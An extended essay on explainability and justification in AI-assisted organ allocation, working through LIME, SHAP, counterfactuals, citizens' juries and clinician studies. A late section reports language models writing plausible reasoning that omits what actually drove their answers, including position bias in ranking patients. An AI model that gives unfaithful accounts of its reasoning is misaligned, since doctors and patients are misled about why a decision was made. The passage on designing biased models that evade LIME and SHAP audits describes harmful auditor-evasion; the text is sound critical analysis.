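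Behind this reply is a standard called accountability for reasonableness, which the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed in the 1990s for decisions about which treatments health insurers should cover. They thought reasonable people would go on disagreeing about what a fair distribution is, so institutions needed a process that even those who disagreed with the result could accept as fair. It has four conditions:

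1. Publicity: the institution makes its decisions and the reasons for them public.
2. Relevance: fair-minded people would accept those reasons as relevant to meeting health needs with limited resources.
3. Revision and appeals: people can challenge decisions, and the institution can change them in response to new evidence or arguments.
4. Enforcement: somebody makes sure that the institution meets the first three conditions.

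A transplant service that used a black box could still meet the first and last conditions by publishing its ranking rule, its reasons for using the network and its test results, and by letting a regulator audit them. The other two conditions are harder to meet, because the service could not show that only relevant facts had influenced a forecast, and a patient who doesn't know what influenced it would have little basis for an appeal.

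### A black-box forecast inside a public rule

One answer draws on public reason, the idea that institutions with power over everyone should justify their rules on grounds that people with different moral views could accept. Public reason requires good grounds and a real chance to challenge them, but it does not obviously require that people understand how every tool works internally. Existing liver allocation scores depend on laboratory machines that few patients or surgeons could explain. People trust the readings because laboratories check the machines against samples with known values.

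Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers on the question and found no consensus and no trend towards one. They complain that defenders of explainability often write as if a black box made the decision alone. Blackman and Veerapen argue that if people make the decision with help from a black box, patients can still understand and appeal the process those people followed.

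Rueda and colleagues accept part of this. They stress that a prediction is not yet a decision, and would allow black boxes in some circumstances. For example, accuracy may matter more than explainability when there are three livers and no more than three compatible patients, because nobody will go without. When a hospital can't explain a prediction, they want the hospital to explain why it adopted the system, what precautions the developers took against bias, and which ethical criteria guide the distribution.

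Under the benefit rule, Patient B lost the liver to C because C's expected gain was one year greater. Suppose a neural network had made the forecasts and a published rule had done the subtraction.

| B's complaint | What the hospital could do |
|---|---|
| "One of my blood results was wrong." | Correct it, run the network again and recalculate the ranking |
| "Years gained shouldn't decide who gets a liver." | Defend or change the rule, which is public |
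| "You should count how good the extra years will be, not just how many." | Defend or change the target, which is also public |
| "The network underestimates people like me." | Compare past forecasts with how long similar patients lived, if there were enough of them |
| "Why do I have six years without a transplant, and not four?" | Say how accurate such forecasts usually are, but not why B got this one |
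| "It has missed something unusual about my illness." | Ask a specialist, who may be unable to tell whether the network has already allowed for it |

The hospital can answer the first three complaints, including the one about what allocation is for, without knowing how the black box works. It has no good answer to the last two, and when patients are this closely matched, those two may determine who gets the liver.

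B's specialist could read a short formula to see which facts raised or lowered the forecast, and judge whether those facts already reflected the unusual illness. If the forecast came from a network, the specialist could instead change one input at a time and see how the forecast changed, as people did to find the faults in the British liver score. This would help if the illness was among the inputs. A service that uses a black box should at least let patients and doctors test it this way.

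A public rule also explains less when the ranking depends more on forecasts. Forecasts carry just under half of the weight in the American lung score, and a patient can check the rest, such as points for blood type and distance. The British liver score consists entirely of one forecast minus another. If a black box produced both forecasts, a patient would learn very little from the published formula about why they ranked where they did.

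In *Beyond generic principles*, Primc (2026) warns that tools for explaining individual predictions don't let anyone audit the logic that ranks one patient above another. Primc would more readily accept an opaque but more accurate model to help a patient decide whether to take an offered organ, provided the patient consents to its use. For allocation, Primc would require more explainability, even if that makes the model somewhat less accurate, because allocation has to be fair to everyone on the list. This distinction seems right because a patient with an offer can choose whether to rely on the forecast, while patients on a waiting list can't each choose the model that ranks them.

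### What doctors could learn by looking inside

Most arguments for explainability concern what hospitals owe to patients. In *Critical Engagement*, Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026) add that doctors can learn from a model they can understand. In one of their examples, a doctor prefers one treatment and a model recommends another. The doctor sees that the model gave weight to the patient's ethnicity, investigates, and discovers a genetic risk they had overlooked. In another case, the doctor might see that the model had made a mistake and reject its advice.

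If a doctor disagrees with a black-box model that has an excellent record, both options are bad. Keeping the original plan probably means worse treatment, while deferring to the model means abandoning a considered judgement without knowing what was wrong with it. The doctor also learns nothing that would help the next patient.

The evidence that explanations improve doctors' decisions is mixed. Lim and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations made people less likely to over-rely on automated advice, though the effect depended on the type of explanation and the subject. They also discuss research in which explanations did not help clinicians who failed to understand their implications, and conclude that clinicians need better training and better-designed explanations. Blackman and Veerapen cite a finding that clinicians struggle to tell accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones.

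Lim and colleagues present critical engagement as one benefit of transparency that greater accuracy could outweigh. In transplantation, the benefit is most direct for a surgeon considering an offer. It is weaker for a national ranking, because no doctor reviews every forecast, and Sarah Meredith's doctors could not have overruled her score. The people who maintain a score could still benefit, because a liver specialist who saw a cancer diagnosis lengthen a patient's forecast would want to know why.

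### Does explainability cost accuracy?

Cynthia Rudin denies that hospitals usually have to give up accuracy to get an explainable model. When data consist of meaningful, well-organised facts such as age and test results, she argues, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. For example, her three if-then rules for predicting arrests are about as accurate as a secret commercial model that American courts use. If many models fit the data almost equally well, at least one is likely to be simple. An interpretable model also makes it easier to spot errors in the data, and correcting them can improve accuracy.

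Blackman and Veerapen object on logical grounds that explainable models are only some of all possible models, so the best explainable model can't be more accurate than the best model overall. This is true, but the two could be equally accurate. A hospital also has to choose from models that somebody has built and tested, and the best of those may well be explainable.

In transplantation, the evidence mostly supports Rudin. Two recent reviews, Sharma, Kamal and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in heart and lung transplantation*, and Borakati, Agilinko and colleagues (2026), in *The applications of artificial intelligence in liver transplantation*, report many comparisons between machine learning and simpler methods. These are some of the larger ones for forecasts of what happens after a transplant, using the c-statistic, on which 0.5 is no better than chance:

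| Forecast | Patients | Existing score or regression | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within a year of a heart transplant | 56,477 | 0.66 | 0.66 (neural network) |
| Death after a lung transplant | 19,900 | 0.55 | 0.62 (random forest) |
| Survival after a liver transplant | 62,294 | 0.620 | 0.622 (random forest) |

A random forest combines the results of many decision trees, which makes it hard to follow. In the lung study, a form of regression that selects its own variables reached 0.61, so nearly all of the improvement was possible without a black box. Machine learning did better in some other studies. In one, it raised the c-statistic for liver graft survival at one year from 0.62 to 0.71.

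The gains look larger for predicting deaths on the waiting list. Borakati and colleagues describe neural networks that beat the MELD liver score by 0.05 to 0.16, but the studies were small or did not test the networks on outside data. However, a network trained on British records outperformed MELD-based scores when researchers tested it in Australia. Decision trees, which people can follow if the trees are small enough, have also beaten an earlier version of MELD. Simulations suggest that using them could reduce both deaths and the disadvantage to women.

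Some of the highest scores fall when models are tested on new patients. A lung model scored 0.958 on the international registry it was trained on and 0.852 at a hospital in South Korea. Of the 196 liver studies in the review, only 27 tested a model on an unrelated population. Models built from one country's registry have worked less well in other countries, partly because countries treat patients differently and record different information.

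The way researchers divide their data can also exaggerate accuracy. In a study of 59,590 American adults, a random forest scored 0.893 when the researchers shuffled the records, which let the model learn from later patients and be tested on earlier ones. It scored only 0.657 when they tested it on patients who came after those it had learned from, which is how a hospital would have to use it. London's demand for realistic testing would therefore rule out some black boxes that seem most accurate.

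Sharma and colleagues suggest that the main limit on accuracy is the data, because registries leave out much of what determines survival. A more complex model can't recover facts that nobody recorded. One of the stronger results in their review came from a neural network that was designed to be interpretable and used only nine clinical facts. It scored between 0.78 and 0.83 at predicting deaths after heart transplants in the United States, continental Europe, Scandinavia and China.

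Black boxes may gain an advantage in accuracy as images become part of the data. A team in Toronto built a model to judge whether donor lungs kept working outside the body by a machine were fit to transplant. Adding a neural network that read X-rays of the lungs raised the model's score from 0.88 to 0.94. This model assesses organs and doesn't rank patients, but a forecast of survival could use scans in a similar way. The choice between accuracy and explainability may not last even for images, since Rueda and colleagues point to newer networks that have analysed medical images both accurately and explainably.

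Hospitals do not yet have to choose between an interpretable score and an authorised black box for allocating hearts or lungs. Sharma and colleagues, whose search ran to the end of May 2026, knew of no tool in their review with US marketing authorisation or a European CE mark for allocating organs or deciding whether to accept one. The liver review found only one AI tool that had reached a randomised trial, and it was designed to set doses of an anti-rejection drug.

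In a 2022 discussion of liver allocation, Rueda and colleagues assumed that forecasts of graft survival could improve only if the system became less explainable. Later evidence makes their position easier to defend, because a fair procedure may be possible with little or no loss of accuracy.

### What two citizens' juries chose

Members of the public don't necessarily share the philosophers' concern for explanations. In February 2019, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, studied two citizens' juries, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. Each brought together 18 people, chosen to resemble the population of England, for five days of evidence and discussion. The jurors compared three imaginary systems:

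- System A gave a full explanation but was less accurate than a human expert.
- System B gave a partial explanation and was as accurate as an expert.
- System C gave no explanation but was more accurate than an expert.

They then voted on which system should be used in each of four situations.

| Situation | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
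| Selecting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Jurors who preferred the black box for kidneys said it would result in fewer failed transplants and wasted organs. Some also thought it fairer, because it would select on suitability alone. They valued explanations more in the other two fields, where people could use them to improve a job application or stay out of trouble. One juror worried that the kidney data would favour people who were already healthier, since those too ill for a transplant would hardly appear in it.

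The kidney vote is strong evidence that people will give up explanations in exchange for accuracy when a life may depend on it. Rueda and colleagues cite another study in which people tended to make the same choice about scarce medical treatments. But the organisers of the kidney vote set the accuracy levels to give jurors a clear choice, without trying to match real systems. We therefore can't infer from the vote what people would choose if the black box were only slightly more accurate, as it often is in transplantation.

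The jurors also seem to have thought mainly about the patient who gets the kidney. They felt that patients mostly needed to know they had been matched, and one group compared this to winning the lottery, where nobody cares what order the balls came out in. A patient who was passed over might care a good deal about how the decision was made.

The witnesses may also have influenced the comparison. The jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney, but in the recruitment and criminal justice cases they heard from people who would use the systems, not from people who would be subject to them.

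Some jurors who chose the black box still valued explanations. In the kidney case, 13 of the 36 jurors said it was very or fairly important for a patient to receive one, and at least ten of those 13 must have voted for System C. Jurors also expected a doctor to tell patients the result and answer their questions.

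## Do explanations generated after a decision show why it was made?

The citizens' jurors expected doctors to answer patients' questions, but no doctor can answer questions about a black-box forecast by reading the model. The usual substitute is a post hoc explanation, typically produced by running the model on altered versions of the case and recording how the output changes. These explanations can help developers decide what to investigate, but they are much less reliable for telling a patient why they ranked low. The two most popular methods, LIME and SHAP, can hide an effect that the patient would have good reason to challenge.

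An invented priority score shows how. It uses two facts about a patient, and a higher score brings an earlier offer.

| | No tumour | Tumour |
|---|---|---|
| **Younger** | 10 | 6 |
| **Older** | 12 | 4 |

Age always changes the score, adding two points for older patients without a tumour and subtracting two for older patients with one. A table of four numbers can be understood without software, but because we can see all four, we can check the explanation the software would give an older patient with a tumour who asks why they scored only 4.

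### LIME fits a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It makes altered copies of a case, runs the black box on each copy, and fits a simple formula to the results, counting copies more if they resemble the original. It looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

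Here f is the black box, and L measures how poorly g approximates f near the case x. The term πₓ gives more weight to copies close to x, and Ω penalises complicated formulas.

The invented score allows only four versions of a patient. Suppose that a version's weight halves for each fact that differs from the patient's own. The best-fitting formula is then:

score ≈ 11.8 − 0.7 (if older) − 6.7 (if tumour)

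This gives the patient 4.4, which is close to the true score of 4, and suggests that age hardly mattered. But the patient would have scored two points more if younger. If each difference cut a version's weight to a tenth instead of a half, the figure for age would be −1.6. The explanation therefore depends on a setting that has nothing to do with the patient.

The formula goes wrong because it can give age only one effect, while age raises the score for some patients and lowers it for others. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a simple formula may not be faithful if the black box is highly non-linear even close to the case. They suggest estimating how well the formula fits and telling the user.

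### SHAP divides a score among the inputs

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, developed, uses an idea from game theory called the Shapley value. It is a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the patient's score and a starting point. The share of input i is:

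φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

F is the set of all inputs, and the sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i. The vertical bars denote the number of inputs in a group, and f(S) is the model's output when it is given only the patient's values for the inputs in S. In words, SHAP adds the inputs one at a time, records how much the output changes when it adds input i, and averages that change over every possible order.

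Two inputs can come in only two orders. Take a younger patient without a tumour, who scores 10, as the starting point.

- If age comes first, the score rises from 10 to 12, and the tumour then lowers it from 12 to 4. Age contributes +2 and the tumour −8.
- If the tumour comes first, the score falls from 10 to 6, and age then lowers it from 6 to 4. The tumour contributes −4 and age −2.

Age therefore gets ½(2 − 2) = 0, and the tumour gets ½(−8 − 4) = −6. The shares correctly add up to the difference between 10 and 4. But a patient who thought the 0 meant that age made no difference would be wrong, because age changes the score whether or not there is a tumour.

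Comparing this patient with a younger one who also has a tumour makes the problem more serious. The younger patient scores 6, and SHAP gives age 0 and the tumour −4. The two patients differ only in age, but SHAP attributes the whole difference in their scores to the tumour they both have. A lawyer looking for age discrimination would find a zero for age in both explanations.

The shares also depend on the starting point. Lundberg and Lee start from the model's average prediction. If a hospital's patients were divided equally among the four kinds, the average score would be 8, and the older patient's shares would be −0.5 for age and −3.5 for the tumour. If the starting point were a younger patient with a tumour, age would get −2 and the tumour 0. Both divisions are arithmetically correct, but the first compares the patient's score with the average and the second compares it with a younger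 patient's, and the patient may not know which comparison the hospital chose.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing up a prediction satisfies three reasonable conditions, including that the shares add up to the right total. This is a good argument for SHAP over the alternatives, but it does not show that dividing up the prediction is the right way to answer a patient's question. When two facts work together, as age and the tumour do here, there may be no informative way to split their joint effect.

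### "You would have ranked higher if"

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the result, without dividing the result among them. EU judges suggested that this form of explanation might satisfy the legal duty to explain. The older patient with a tumour would have scored 6 if younger and 12 without the tumour. Anyone can check both statements by recalculating the score.

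Neither statement helps the patient get a higher score, since nobody can choose to become younger or remove a tumour. Under a score based on need, such advice could even be perverse, because the patient would have ranked higher with worse blood results. Counterfactuals were popularised with loans in mind. A loan applicant might be able to pay off a debt and apply again, but a patient on a waiting list often can do nothing comparable.

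Counterfactuals are more useful to a patient who wants to challenge the score. "You would have scored two points more if you were younger" reveals the effect of age that SHAP's zero concealed. It is therefore risky to leave unchangeable facts out of counterfactuals, as developers often do to keep the advice realistic. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* (Alalawi, 2026), for example, uses software that looks for changes in blood results that would move a patient to a healthier predicted stage, while holding demographic facts fixed. That is sensible for planning treatment, but in an allocation score it would hide any effect of age or sex from the people most likely to object to it.

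Some evidence suggests that people find counterfactual explanations easier to use. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment that randomly assigned 118 people to counterfactuals, LIME or a third method. Counterfactuals did significantly better on understanding, trust and satisfaction, though the participants were not medical experts.

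A list of counterfactuals can still mislead by what it leaves out. Many changes might have raised a patient's rank, and the software's designers choose which ones to show. A patient's rank also depends on the other patients being ranked, so a change that would have been enough to raise it last week might not be enough today.

### How the methods fail on real models

Real models have far more than two inputs, and the methods for explaining them often contradict one another. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on four datasets. When a model sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the most important words. The researchers also interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had met such disagreements in their own work. In 86% of responses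 to a separate survey, people either settled the disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them.

Medical models have the same problem. Alalawi trained five models to recognise stages of liver disease from the records of 615 people, then compared the five facts that SHAP ranked as most important with LIME's top five. The two lists shared between one and four facts, depending on the model and the stage. SHAP's own rankings were more consistent, with nearly the same order for all three models built from decision trees. In *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, the rankings from SHAP, LIME and a third method barely correlated, with a maximum correlation of 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement.

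These disagreements can arise even when every method has calculated correctly, because the methods measure different things. SHAP compares a patient with a baseline that may be very different from them, while LIME describes how the model behaves for similar cases. But a hospital with several defensible explanations can choose the least awkward one.

An explanation can also change while the decision stays the same. LIME picks its altered copies at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified this sampling as a source of uncertainty. Alalawi notes that repeated runs can rank the facts differently for the same patient, so a patient who asked twice might get two different explanations of the same score. Krishna and colleagues cite earlier work that also found SHAP unstable.

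Retraining a model can have a similar effect. *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data* compares lung cancer models trained on different proportions of cancer cases. As cancer became rarer in the data, the ten facts LIME ranked as most important overlapped less with those for a model trained on equal numbers of cases with and without cancer. Some of this change may be accurate, because retraining can change what a model relies on. Even so, a transplant service that updates its model every year would have to explain to the same patient why the reasons have changed.

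Developers can even design a biased model so that LIME and SHAP don't reveal its bias. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) confirmed earlier findings that this is possible, and also found that some combinations of the two methods detected bias much better than either did alone. An auditor who suspects that a score uses a forbidden fact should therefore not accept the developer's explanations as proof that it doesn't.

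### What the mathematics rules out

Some of these problems would remain even with better software. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit for all methods that are both *complete* and *linear*, as SHAP is. A method is complete if the shares it gives to the inputs add up to the difference between the prediction and the starting point. It is linear if, when a model just adds up a separate effect for each input, an input's share depends only on that input's effect.

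A doctor might use an input's share to judge whether increasing that input would raise or lower the forecast. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, no way of reading the shares can guarantee that the doctor does better than a coin toss. Doing better here means that the doctor's accuracy when the forecast rises and accuracy when it falls add up to more than 1. A coin toss would be right half the time in each case, for a total of 1.

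The proof works because the share depends partly on how the model behaves at the starting point, which may be far from the patient. Changing the model's behaviour elsewhere can therefore give the share any value, even if its behaviour near the patient stays the same. Two models could give a patient's age the same share even though one ranks slightly older patients higher and the other ranks them lower.

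This result describes the worst case, and explanations of a particular hospital's model might be more reliable. But Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks trained on real data. SHAP was close to random guessing at predicting whether raising or lowering an input would be better. LIME and other local methods could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was about as good as chance.

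The theorem does not cover simple linear models, for which SHAP gives the right answer. But SHAP is least needed for these models because anyone can read their weights.

People already draw conclusions that the theorem does not support. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of who should be eligible for clinical trials, which took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit. Values near zero do not show this, just as the 0 for age did not mean that age had no effect on the invented score.

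The suggested remedy is to decide exactly what to find out and then run the model many times. For example, changing a patient's age while keeping everything else the same shows whether age affects the model's output. People found the age effect in the British liver score in much the same way.

### Should medicine rely on them?

Several critics think hospitals should not treat explanations generated after a decision as a safeguard. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) mainly object that LIME and SHAP rationalise a prediction after the fact, a criticism Babic and others made of medical AI in 2021. LIME builds a second model that happens to reach the same result for one person, then reports that model's weights as if they explained the original model's prediction. The weights will be different for the next person, because the second model is linear and cannot match a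 nonlinear model everywhere.

LIME's explanations are easier to defend for one patient's diagnosis than for a ranking, which compares patients. LIME is meant to give only a local description, and a fact may well matter more for one patient than for another. But if LIME uses one formula for B and another for C, comparing the two explanations will not show why C came first.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that current explainability methods give false hope of explaining individual medical decisions. They wanted hospitals to rely on rigorous testing of the model instead. They also warned that a coloured map over an X-ray shows which areas influenced the model's output but not which features in those areas mattered. A doctor who sees a bright patch over the lung may assume that the output was based on the same shadow the doctor noticed.

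The best defence of these methods is that they help developers find faults before anyone uses a model. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a program that classified online messages as being about Christianity or atheism. It was right 94% of the time on messages held back for testing, which would have persuaded many people to trust it. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism, so the program had learned a pattern specific to that set of messages.

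A developer doesn't have to trust a lead like this completely, because they can delete the headers, retrain the program and see whether it still works. A patient who receives an explanation in a letter can't test it this way. The same approach could help developers with transplant models. Sharma and colleagues list a neural network trained on 8,008 American records to predict when a new heart will fail to work properly. Its developers used explanation software to identify the 20 most important facts about donors and recipients. If a patient's record number appeared on such a list, the developers would know that something was wrong.

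*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which explanations failed to reveal that a model relied on irrelevant patterns, and other research in which some coloured maps did not depend on the model they were supposed to explain. Developers still have to test a model even if they see nothing suspicious in an explanation.

### What clinicians do with explanations

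Regulators have hoped that explanations would let doctors spot a model's mistakes. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2023) is the largest direct test of this. The researchers asked 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model, and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half the clinicians also saw explanations.

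The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. The model's explanations were coloured maps of the areas that had influenced it most. They highlighted bones instead of lungs, because bone density reveals age. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

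Smaller studies have since compared AI advice with and without explanations. Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and a junior obstetric doctor to estimate fetal age from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and then with an explanation as well. The model compared parts of each image with parts of its training images, and the explanation showed these matches. It was not strictly a post hoc explanation, because it came from the model's own method. The systematic review of medical imaging describes a similar study, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans.

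| Study | Measure | No AI | AI | AI with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues, ordinary model | Correct diagnoses | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Jabbour and colleagues, biased model | Correct diagnoses | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| Neurosurgeons | Correct readings | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Nicolson and colleagues | Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |

In the last three rows, the improvement from adding an explanation was small enough to be due to chance. The benefit could still be real in the *JAMA* study, where plausible effects range from a 2.7 percentage point drop in accuracy to a 7.2 point gain. But even a 7.2 point gain would not have made up for the damage the biased model did.

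The averages in the ultrasound study don't show how much the effect of explanations varied between participants. Some did worse with explanations than without, and nothing the researchers knew about them beforehand predicted who would benefit. Participants became slightly more confident when they saw explanations, though their accuracy did not clearly improve. The study had only ten participants, and they always saw the explanations last, so practice may account for part of any improvement.

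Doctors may not look at explanations when they need them most. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues tracked the gaze of 19 intensive care doctors in a simulation for *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*. The doctors looked longer at unsafe advice than at safe advice, but they did not pay noticeably more attention to any of the four kinds of explanation when the advice was unsafe. A 2025 simulation, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, had the same result. Doctors stopped unsafe recommendations more often than safe ones, though not always, so they seem to have used their own medical knowledge to catch the errors.

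Explanations generated after a decision are better at making advice acceptable than at showing why it was given. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), clinicians accepted advice more readily when it came with an explanation in clinical terms than with SHAP values or no explanation. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024), which tested members of the public and medical students, found that the format of an explanation often mattered more than its content. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, heart specialists and other staff liked SHAP charts, and many felt that the charts agreed with their clinical experience. One said that the top factor "matches what I would have guessed". This agreement is reassuring, but a chart can match a doctor's expectations and still misrepresent how the model produced its result.

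Other results are more encouraging. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* reports that when people and an AI system had both misjudged a radiology report, the AI's explanation of its wrong answer helped people find the right one. A 2026 review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, concludes that explanations often, but not always, raised clinicians' trust in accurate systems and lowered it in error-prone ones.

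None of these experiments asked people to rank patients for a scarce treatment. Their results may be too optimistic for a national organ list, because nobody looks at every forecast on it, whereas a clinician with one X-ray can check the advice against the image.

### When a language model gives its own reasons

A language model can produce an explanation without LIME or SHAP. Many models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A doctor would find these steps much easier to read than a chart of Shapley values, but they may not describe what determined the answer.

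Turpin, Michael and others showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions after a set of worked examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A), even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Those models are now old, but newer medical research suggests that the problem persists.

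*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a test in which Afolabi and colleagues removed one step at a time from a model's written reasoning on medical questions and checked whether the answer changed. Removing a step made a difference for only about 10% of the steps, and it improved the answer about as often as it made it worse. If the answers had depended on these steps in the way they appeared to, removing them should usually have made the answers worse.

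The 10% figure probably understates how much the reasoning as a whole matters. If two steps each support the same conclusion, removing either one may not change the answer, although removing both would. Tests of this kind can also overstate the reasoning's importance. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), which concerns models that interpret medical images, warns that a model may change its answer after researchers alter its reasoning simply because it follows whatever text it is given. The change would then not show that the original reasoning had produced the original answer.

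According to the review of clinical reasoning tests, a model's reasoning can be complete and correct without having caused its answer, so a doctor cannot detect unfaithful reasoning by checking whether it is medically sound. In Gandhi and Balas's experiment, the GPT-5 model usually chose whichever patient came first in the prompt. No medical fact explains that pattern, so even a convincing justification would leave out part of the cause if it mentioned only medical facts.

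A hospital could test a stated reason by changing the fact it cites. If a model writes that C should get the liver because C has more years to gain, staff can swap the two patients' forecasts, keep everything else the same, and ask again. They should also repeat the test with the patients listed in the opposite order. If the model still chooses C when C has less to gain, the stated reason did not determine its choice.

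## What would justify a ranking, beyond explaining it?

Suppose the model changes its choice when staff swap the two patients' forecasts. The hospital then knows that years gained drove the choice, but not whether years gained *should* decide who gets a liver. Philosophers separate these questions by distinguishing motivating reasons, which actually lead an agent to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of an act whether or not they move the agent.

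Babic and colleagues illustrate the difference between explaining an act and justifying it with John, who thinks he may have caught a blood-borne disease. He donates blood because he knows that the blood service will test it and tell him the result. This motivating reason fully explains his donation but doesn't justify it, because he had better reason to go to his doctor, who could have tested him without any risk to other patients.

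Babic and colleagues argue that people who lose out in an automated decision mainly need normative reasons. In their view, LIME and SHAP are supposed to provide motivating reasons but don't. The two methods don't provide good normative reasons either, because approximating a model isn't reliably connected to anything morally important. Babic and colleagues think we can trust a model without understanding how it works if it is reliable and people can justify the benefits and harms it produces.

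### Appeal judges and red sports cars

Their main comparison is with appeal courts. An American federal appeal judge usually accepts the facts as the trial court found them, then checks for legal errors and asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound. The appeal judge does not try to find out whether the trial judge, perhaps a former prosecutor, was really moved by sympathy for the police, which even the trial judge may not know.

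Babic and colleagues also imagine a simple, public rule for allocating organs that weighs the right factors sensibly but cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Everyone can understand this rule, and understanding it makes them trust it less, so transparency isn't enough to justify a rule. But the example also supports transparency, because people could object to the penalty only once they knew about it. If a neural network had applied the same penalty, sports car owners might never have found out.

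### Tom's place in the queue

Another of their imaginary patients, Tom, learns that an automated system has put him low in the queue for a kidney and demands to know why. Justifying his place would mean comparing his need, his chance of a successful transplant and his expected survival with those of the other patients. It might also mean applying limits that hold whatever the consequences, such as never counting a patient's race.

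Babic and colleagues then consider an extreme version of Tom's case, in which the queue has 50 white patients in their fifties, all in poor health, and 50 Black patients in their twenties, all in good health. The white patients fill the first 50 places, and Tom, who is Black, is 57th. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify this order. Their doubt seems hasty, since a rule that put the sickest first could produce it. Whether the order is acceptable depends partly on the rule behind it and on whether that rule measures sickness equally well in both groups.

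They also consider the defence that coin flips decided everyone's place in the queue. A fair lottery can be just even when its result is lopsided. But it would put all 50 white patients first only about once in 10²⁹ draws, so nobody should accept this defence without proof that the lottery took place. This justification by process depends on how the ranking was actually produced.

Babic and colleagues say that patients have the strongest claim to a justification in sensitive decisions about scarce resources. Having to give reasons checks the power of those who decide, makes society stop and think, and shows respect for patients who may not get what they need. Babic and colleagues do not say whether a justification should appeal to the process, the outcome or both.

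European law does not clearly recognise a claim to justification. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* that the GDPR contains no explicit duty to justify a decision. The AI Act refers to the related idea of accountability but does not use the word "justification".

### Publishing the design

A transplant service can't hold a moral debate with every patient on its list. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, suggest justifying the system once, in public, and then showing that it treats everyone by the same rule. They call their proposal design publicity. The designers publish four things, which the British liver score can illustrate:

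| What to publish | For the liver score |
|---|---|
| The goal, and any moral limits on pursuing it | More years of life and fewer deaths on the list |
| How the designers turned the goal into something measurable | Days gained, counted only within five years |
| How well the system achieves the goal, and how they tested it | Deaths and years gained, including results by age and diagnosis |
| Proof that the same rule applies to everyone | Records showing that nobody bypassed the score |

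The second row is the most useful for allocation because it would have shown the five-year cap next to the goal it was supposed to serve. Anyone comparing the two could have asked why a sixth year of life doesn't count.

To show why the last row matters, Loi and colleagues imagine a hospital that allocates a life-saving treatment by lottery. The person in charge recognises the head physician's son and gives him the treatment without entering him in the draw. The rule was fair, but the hospital did not apply it to everyone. Retraining a model can cause a similar problem, because two identical patients may get different scores a month apart. Loi and colleagues would require the service to announce such changes and justify them by a considerable gain in performance.

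They conclude that if the design is justified and the service applies it consistently, every resulting decision is just, even when a forecast turns out to be wrong. They borrow this idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that whatever distribution results from just institutions is just. The argument is convincing for errors that could have happened to anyone, but less so if the errors fall mostly on one group or if a patient's doctor can point to a mistake in that patient's forecast.

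### Room to object

Patients in that position need a way to challenge the decision. In a 2022 article, Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer argued that explainability is not enough to make an algorithmic decision system legitimate, and that the key requirements are justifiability and contestability. Contestability means people can challenge a decision and get it changed if they are right. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), which discusses their argument, adds that people can contest a rule or an input only if the decision-maker recorded it.

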